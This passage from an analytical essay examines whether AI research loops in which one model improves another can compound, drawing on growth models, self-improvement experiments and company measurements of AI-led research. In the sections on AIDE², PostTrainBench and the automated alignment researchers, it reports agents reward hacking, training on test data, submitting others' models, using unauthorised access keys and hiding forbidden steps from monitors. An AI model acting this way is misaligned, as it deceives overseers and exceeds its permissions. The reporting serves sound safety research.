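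Tadepalli's own model has a stricter condition. It divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to capability and efficiency must therefore both exceed 1, and a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other. It can in the two-system model, because a gain passes through the improver and the target in turn, whereas capability and efficiency are inputs to the same research.

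The central estimate for capability, 3.45, is well above 1. In simulations that drew every input from its plausible range, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

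### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. Tadepalli's calculation leaves this problem out because its "compute" includes only what is used to run the AI researchers.

Whether the queue stops an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is *2KL/(K+L)*, where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is the labour of people and AI. If *K* and *L* are both 1, effort is 1. With *K* fixed, ten times the labour raises effort to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Economists call inputs like these complements. If they were substitutes, extra labour could raise research effort without limit.

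Whitfill and Wu tested which description fits, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Raw computing power and staff were strong substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58 (anything above 1 counts as substitutes). But experiments may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, so each one needs more computing power as models grow. When they instead measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

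The data cannot show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it practically treats the number of large experiments as constant.

Eth and Davidson reply, in a summary of their paper, that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. But the same algorithms also make the newest models larger in effect. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithmic advance raises effective computing power for research and training in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson's reply works better if small experiments are enough. Even then, a fixed ability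 to extrapolate from small runs to large ones gives a one-off gain. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to escape the bottleneck this way.

Another reply is that computing power need not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that raise one another's productivity, with higher economic output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent such growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. AlphaEvolve's work on chip design is a small real example of software research being applied to hardware, though its effect on the supply of computing power is unknown.

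In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil described the disputed idea as better AI using a fixed pool of computing power, and roughly fixed real data, so much more efficiently that the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude. He still thinks the evidence for this is insufficient and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. He expects AI research to be fully automated soon, perhaps in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear as progress speeds up. Patel reports that both consider the difference fairly small, and that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

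In the two-system model, if there is a hard bottleneck, a better improver eventually no longer makes the target grow faster. The exponent *q* falls to zero, and the target returns to linear growth even though the return path is still open. But a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power would hold back a system that edits itself just as much, so the slowdown is not evidence that splitting the loop contains it.

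### Rounds, ceilings and scales

Infinite growth in finite time comes from using continuous equations. Ord shows that a loop with rounds of fixed length cannot produce it, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for ability to become infinite by a finite date. Even with fixed rounds, if *p* = 2 and *q* = 0.6, the number of digits in the target's ability would eventually grow by about 10 per cent a round. This is much faster than exponential growth, so ruling out infinite growth provides little reassurance about containment.

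The limits on how far software can improve matter more. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns to research fall as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of computing can do. In Burtsev's version, a loop can amplify its gains for a while and then stop, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the feedback grows. A new architecture could raise the limit and start the process again.

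The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in strength. A straight line on a benchmark is therefore not proof that a split loop is contained. The choice of scale has less effect on whether growth reaches infinity, provided that both measures can rise without limit.

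Reducing each system to one number leaves out much of what research involves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several omissions from its own economic model that apply here too, including research taste, separate sectors for software, hardware and data, and the decision whether to automate. The two-system model also doesn't account for drift.

The exponents may change as ability rises. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because strong growth later can offset weak growth now, and vice versa. An estimate of *r* above 1 is evidence of strong feedback now, but an explosion depends on how strong the feedback is as ability keeps rising.

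## Experiments that hold the improver fixed

Premise 3 is that an improver of constant ability can make only limited gains. The simplest form of the growth model assumes that such an improver adds the same amount every round, so the model cannot show how far a real target would get before the gains slowed or stopped. Several research groups have run loops with a fixed improver. Some also ran the same loop with the return path open, which shows how much of the gain depends on that path.

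### One loop, run both ways

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding benchmarks instead.

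The loop starts with one agent, which can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent looks through the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent tries ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The loop discards agents that can no longer edit code, because they could not produce successors, and archives all the others, even if they score worse than their parents.

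An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The loop can therefore return to a mediocre agent whose new feature only becomes useful later. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, the best agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

Over the 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

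Zhang and colleagues then froze the improver, so the original agent wrote every change, while the archive and the tests worked as before. The best agents reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench and 28 per cent on Polyglot, with most of the progress in the early iterations. On SWE-bench, only about 26 of the 80 agents that the frozen improver produced (32.5 per cent) could still edit code, compared with about 41 of 80 (51.3 per cent) in the full system. This suggests that the better coding agents were also better at modifying agents.

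The search rule mattered as well as the return path. In another variant, the agents still edited themselves, but the loop always chose the highest-scoring one as the parent. It reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30 per cent on Polyglot, almost the same as with the frozen editor. In a variant with no archive, where each agent edited itself and the loop kept only the latest working version, the scores were 23 and 14 per cent. A frozen improver can therefore outperform a self-editing one that has a worse search rule.

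Coding is also an unusually favourable case for a return path, because editing an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at writing poetry may not get better at rewriting its own program. To deal with this, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into one program. A task agent does the tasks, and a meta agent writes changes to the task agent and to itself. In the frozen variant, the original meta agent writes all the changes.

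The loop worked on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the task agent predicted whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics reward design, it wrote the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised on formulas for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. A formula that makes the robot jump scores better than one that makes it stand tall, which still earns a fair score.

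After 100 iterations, the full system scored 0.710 on paper review and the frozen variant 0.0. On robotics, the full system scored 0.372 and the frozen variant 0.213. These are medians of five runs, and both differences were statistically significant.

| Task | Start | Improver frozen | Improver changes too | Share of the full gain made by the frozen improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20% | 39% | 50% | 63% |
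| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14% | 28% | 38% | 58% |
| Robotics reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 49% |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0% |

The paper review result is less dramatic than it looks. The original agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, not because it misjudged every paper. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.710 need not reflect reviewing skill. The typical frozen run failed to fix the format in 100 iterations, but this is stronger evidence that this particular meta agent was weak than that frozen improvers are weak in general.

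In the other three comparisons, the frozen improver made about half to two-thirds of the gain. Closing the return path therefore reduced the gain, but much of the progress did not need that path. There is also no clear evidence that the open return path made the gains accelerate. The *Hyperagents* paper states that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Freezing a better improver

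Another experiment in *Hyperagents* separates two things that the frozen variants combine: being frozen and being a beginner. It uses a measure called improvement@k. A frozen meta agent starts from some task agent and writes up to *k* new ones, each by changing the first agent or one of its descendants. Then

improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the first agent

The best new agent is selected on a separate validation set, so a lucky test result cannot decide the choice. Since the meta agent cannot change during the *k* attempts, the measure reflects how well it improves other agents.

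Zhang and colleagues applied it to a task the loop had never worked on, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems to match human experts' grades. Given 50 attempts, the original meta agent scored an improvement of 0.0. The researchers then froze agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 attempts as well.

| What came from the earlier runs | improvement@50 |
|---|---|
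| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

So nearly all of the benefit in the new field came from the evolved meta agent. Its acquired features included code for comparing scores across generations and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, the agent recorded that an attempt to make the paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, so that the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers, and set out a correction.

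The format problem affects these scores too, because the starting agents again scored 0.0 for answering in the wrong format. But the old and new meta agents, both frozen, faced the same problem with the same number of attempts, and only the new one overcame it. The limit on what a frozen improver can achieve therefore depends heavily on how capable it is when it is frozen.

Letting the evolved meta agent keep changing seems to have added very little. It had already gained 0.620 in 50 iterations while frozen. With 200 iterations and the return path open, the evolved agents reached 0.640 on the grading task, compared with 0.610 for the original agent. The difference was not statistically significant, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvements may accumulate from one run to the next.

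There may have been little room left for improvement. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grading program, scores 0.670 on this test. When the loop started from ProofAutoGrader and an evolved meta agent, with the return path open, it reached 0.700 after 200 iterations. Accuracy on the complete benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller than those from a starting score of 0.0, but they are probably better evidence of skill.

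The evolved meta agent also has a memory, so freezing its code may not have kept its ability strictly constant, as premise 3 requires.

### A fixed agent that improves a research agent

AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI, is closer to automated AI research. It improves an agent that does machine learning research, so the target does the same kind of work as the improver. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call the loop recursive because each round starts from the last accepted rewrite. In the main run, however, the agent that writes the changes stays fixed, so this is a split loop without a return path.

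The target receives a working program and a score to improve. It tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one version. It sees a public score while it works, but its grade depends on private data that it never sees. The tasks cover machine learning, programming contests and the design of harnesses for other agents.

The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the target with their private grades and rewrites the best one so far. This agent is Weco's research agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7, while the target runs on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. A rewrite replaces the current best version only if its average private grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot earn a higher grade by spending more.

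In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

These counts are less impressive than they sound. Suppose that the outer agent learnt nothing from earlier rounds, and that every version, including the original, was a random draw from the same range of quality. The *n*th version would then be the best so far with probability 1/*n*, so the expected number of accepted rewrites would be

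1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

With random draws, three runs would produce 12 or 13 improvements in total on average, and the three real runs produced 13. The timing of the improvements in the main run is better evidence that they built on one another. That run accepted five rewrites after step 27, while random draws would give about 1.3. But the other two runs found fewer improvements than the main one, so its result may partly be luck.

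The calculation also shows one way improvement could be "limited". With random draws from an unchanging range, improvements never stop completely, but doubling the number of rounds adds only about 0.7 to the expected number of improvements. An improver that builds on its earlier work should do better, and one that has run out of ideas will do worse.

The clearest evidence that the target really improved comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

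| Benchmark | Original target | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

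Most of the gain came by step 47. After that, the programming contest score still clearly improved, but the other three scores hardly changed. The frozen Darwin Gödel Machine similarly progressed early and then slowed.

By the end, the target also equalled or outscored Weco's own agent on all four benchmarks, although that agent had written every change. A fixed improver can therefore raise a target above its own level, at least on tasks with a clear score. It only has to find and recognise good changes, which may be easier than performing the tasks that well itself. The gains can be large. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1,858, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original harness with the same budget of $20 a run. The original harness did worse partly because its prompts kept growing, and 48 of its runs in this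 comparison stopped early because the text no longer fitted into the model's input.

### Promoting the improved agent

A target that outperforms its improver is an obvious candidate to replace it. Srikanth and colleagues tried this in what they call an ignition test. They made the version from step 47 the outer agent, with a copy of itself as the target. For comparison, they gave the same target to Weco's own agent. They ran each arrangement three times for 50 steps.

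The promoted agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, and Weco's agent with 0.782. The promoted agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for firm conclusions. The test shows no obvious loss or clear gain from the promotion, and Srikanth and colleagues call it inconclusive.

This result is a reason to doubt that getting better at research automatically makes an agent better at improving research agents. The promoted version had beaten Weco's agent on all four outside benchmarks, though only narrowly on one, but was not detectably better at the outer job. However, 50 steps are too few to rule out a weak return path. In the growth model, such a path had almost no visible effect after 50 steps, and the noise in this experiment would easily hide an effect that small.

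### Did the target learn to cheat?

Premise 3 concerns how far capability grows, but the AIDE² run also provides evidence about direction. A loop that selects for high scores might produce agents good at inflating scores. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on speeding up chip kernels, a task not used in the selection.

The agents had to make a kernel run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then used the kernel to train a small model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed in real training. The original target reward hacked in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39 per cent, the final version in 32 per cent, and Weco's own agent in 39 per cent.

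So the problem became less common during the run, although nobody had selected for that. The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is about nine cases, and the advantage over Weco's agent is only about three. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise, which would fit the result.

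The hidden grades probably also helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score and failed only on the private one. A loop that relied on the public score would have accepted some of them.

Another change shows how hard it is to keep an evaluator completely out of reach. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all test cases if a single one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was sensible and made the test more accurate, but it also meant that code in the target changed how the evaluator behaved, even though the target could not see the private data. Some of the rise in the grade may come from the repaired test instead of better research. The outside benchmarks do not have this problem.

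### Training a different model

The loops above changed harnesses but not model weights. Agents can also train other models, which gives them more to change. PostTrainBench, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small open model, a benchmark to improve on, one graphics processor and ten hours. It has to find or create the training data, choose a method and submit the trained model. The test uses four models and seven benchmarks, which range from school mathematics to health advice.

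The agents run on large commercial models and the targets have at most four billion weights, so nothing from the target feeds back into the improver during the test. The benchmark measures how much different fixed improvers can improve the same targets in the same time. The following scores all come from agents in the Claude Code harness. Rank and colleagues measured the first three, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the other two.

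| Model that runs the agent | Average score of the models it trained |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |

The small models average 7.5 per cent without training by an agent, and the versions their developers trained for general use average 51.1 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 appeared in September 2025, so in less than a year the best result for a Claude model rose from just above the lower average to more than halfway between the two.

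The best score in *TrainExplorer* is higher still, at 39.0 per cent. It comes from the open model GLM-5.2 in a harness that first searches a library of over 300 research papers for training methods and then changes one component at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second, with 36.2 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 per cent in Claude Code, so switching harnesses added about 7 points, as much as the largest single model upgrade in the table.

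As with paper review, part of the improvement is learning to answer in the right form. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises the untrained models' average from 7.5 to 18.1 per cent. But the agents can train models that beat the official ones when the goal is narrow. On a test of function calling, which requires a model to write a correct request to a piece of software, the models GPT-5.6 Sol trained average 94 per cent and the official ones 85, though the official models also have to be good at many other things. On competition mathematics, the best agents' models reach about 12 per cent, against 29 for the official models.

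Rank and colleagues also found agents breaking the rules by training on test questions, submitting an official model in place of their own, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. A language model checks runs for the first two offences, and an offending run receives the untrained model's score. Limiting the target's access to the evaluator would not prevent this, because the agent doing the training is the one that cheats.

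PostTrainBench gives little evidence on whether agents can invent better ways of training, because they can do well by finding good data and applying known methods. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) sets a harder problem. Its agents receive a research group's code and have four hours to improve the training algorithm, the procedure by which a model learns. The benchmark then runs the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model. A better training algorithm could help every later model, including the next improver, so a return path would be most valuable for this kind of gain.

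On the benchmark's scale, 0 means a model that has learnt nothing, 0.1 the original algorithm and 1 a perfect result. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. In 124 attempts, the new code did worse than the old or produced no model.

Most agents also did not address the main question. Of 263 submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 only adjusted settings such as training length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. But the stronger systems attempted such changes more often, so Chi and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the changes.

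The scale makes the agents look weaker than they may be, because a perfect score is often impossible. One task gives a perfect score only if a model predicts every word of ordinary text with certainty. High scores can also mislead. In a task about training a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, several agents reached a perfect score by generating puzzles, computing the best moves and training the model to copy them. This clever method works only where a program can compute the right answer, so it would not help much in training the next research agent.

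Each agent also had only one attempt and could not learn from the final score. The results therefore measure the size of a single step, not where many steps by the same improver would lead.

### Ten alignment failures

A longer series of steps is possible when each training run takes little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small open models to behave better. The experiments covered ten failures, including deception, flattering agreement with the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

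The agents could not simply teach the small models to imitate Claude. The rules prohibited training data from the agent itself or any larger model, and a monitor read the code before every run. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any one of them failed to improve. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

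Scores rose for all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also improved behaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

The comparison with humans is uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to work out an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods, not as a direct contest. The repeated attempts are what matter for premise 3. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, so a fixed improver can do much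 more with a few dozen attempts than with one.

The direction of change depended on how broad the evaluator was. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The monitoring also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, some imitated the benchmark in their training data, and some hid forbidden steps from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but a loop without such checks might have kept them, because the cheating was meant to raise scores.

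In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran the other automated researchers. The earlier target was a small model that nobody would use for research. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early Opus 4.8 came close to the released version on the ten failures, though this does not show that it was equally well aligned overall.

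### How limited the gains are

All the results of these experiments fit the weaker reading of premise 3, that gains per round do not grow. Gains per round did not clearly grow with any frozen improver. But they did not clearly grow in the loops with a return path either, so the experiments cannot show that freezing the improver kept them from growing. Most of the experiments lasted between 50 and 200 rounds, too short to distinguish a loop that never compounds from one that compounds slowly.

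Slowdowns in the frozen Darwin Gödel Machine and in the second half of the AIDE² run give some support to the stronger reading, that the gains eventually run out, but AIDE² was still accepting improvements at step 85. A slowdown can also come from the target instead of the improver, because a harness can only get so much out of a fixed model and a benchmark has a maximum score.

Under either reading, "limited" means that a particular improver, with its present skills, tools and budget, can improve a given target only up to some point. The gains could still be large, and the target could become more capable than its improver. Nobody can yet calculate that point in advance, and the evolved meta agent in *Hyperagents* shows how far it can move when the improver gets better.

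The word "constant" in premise 3 therefore matters more than the word "limited". Every agent on PostTrainBench was a fixed improver with a limited result, yet the results more than tripled from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic kept releasing better models. Developers can also use the loop itself to improve the improver. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks in which agents train other models. Training the agents' own model on the records of that work then makes it better at the same job.

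## When the improved model becomes the next researcher

Researchers at AI companies routinely use each new model to help build the next one. This is succession, the return path in which an improved target becomes the next improver. Premise 2, that only the target changes in a split loop, can therefore be false of such a company over a few releases even if it is true on any given day.

### Three releases

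Suppose people working without AI would need twelve months to develop a new model. Model 1 makes the work 1.5 times as fast, model 2 twice as fast and model 3 three times as fast. These speed-ups are invented, but the setup is the usual one.

| Project | Who does the research | What changes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | People and model 1 | Model 2 | 8 months |
| Second release | People and model 2 | Model 3 | 6 months |
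| Third release | People and model 3 | Model 4 | 4 months |

Someone inspecting the loop during any one of these projects would find it split, because the model doing the research and the model in training have different weights and neither can edit itself. Even the arrow test can miss the cycle. If the diagram has one entry for each model, the arrows run from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and never return to an earlier model. The cycle appears only when the entries are the two jobs that persist from one release to the next, researcher and trainee. The researcher makes the trainee more capable, and the trainee becomes the next researcher when it is released.

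Even with succession, the intervals keep shrinking only if the gains around the cycle outpace the rising difficulty of the research, as in the two-system growth model. In the AIDE² ignition test, promoting the improved agent brought no clear benefit. But that test changed only a harness, whereas a release usually changes the weights as well. On PostTrainBench, the later Claude models were much better than the earlier ones at training other models.

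### What the companies measure

Anthropic gave its first detailed account of AI building "its own successor" in June 2026, in Favaro and Clark's essay *When AI builds itself*. According to the essay, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

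Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, applied standard economic models to the figure. They suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks that estimate is also somewhat too high.

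Anthropic gives a clearer comparison between models by asking each new one to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so real training did not become 52 times as fast. But the rise shows that later models are better at a task that helps build models, which is necessary for succession to have any effect.

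Claude is less reliable at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models for a better next step. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

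Claude agents have also run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

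In September Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator used Epoch AI's scale to rate how automated they were.

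By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Since Claude rated its own independence, a systematic error in its ratings could affect the whole index. The index also does not measure how much the work contributes to the next model.

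In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

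The journalist 龙 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* that by mid-August, the research department's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher. Until June, their total running time had been less than the human total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days' work for every day a person works, but running time is not the same as useful work. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably. Decisions about what to do, or whether to continue, made up only a small part of what the agents wrote.

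Code, running time and experiments could all increase without models improving any faster. In November, OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which also tracks an index of model capability. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic depends on this kind of index.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of succession at a company so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

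The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

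METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other factors had more influence in late 2025. Outsiders can see the benchmark trend but cannot check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

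The rate of progress could also double once and then stay at its new level, without compounding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a steady doubled pace requires AI to contribute more and more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

The argument starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose compute contributes *c* to the growth rate and algorithms contribute *m*. To double the total while compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to rise to a new value *n*, where

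*c* + *n* = 2(*c* + *m*), so *n*/*m* = 2 + *c*/*m*

If compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, and the supply of experiments does not speed up, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.

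Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra roughly estimates that this help must now be about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff report informally.

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, this is evidence that succession is already making the improver stronger. The weak point is the square-root formula, which assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether it can. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

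Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

### Breaking the cycle

The surest way to break the cycle is never to promote a target to researcher. A company would then do all its AI research with people and an old model, however good its newer models became. Going by Anthropic's test, that old model could be one that speeds up training code threefold while competitors use one that speeds it up 52-fold.

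The ban would also have to cover jobs that look less like research. Claude reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and Claude models grade coding sessions and rate how automated research is. A new model that takes over these jobs becomes part of the evaluator, even if it never proposes a change. It could also influence the loop by writing training data for later models.

Freezing the improver at a set ability gives up less at first, because the company can promote new models until one reaches the limit. The frozen improver could still produce large gains, as the experiments with fixed improvers showed, but those gains would no longer make it better at research. It is hard to know when a model has reached the limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure,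 and METR notes that models are approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. A better harness can also make a model with frozen weights more capable, so the company would have to freeze the harness too or retest the whole agent after every change.
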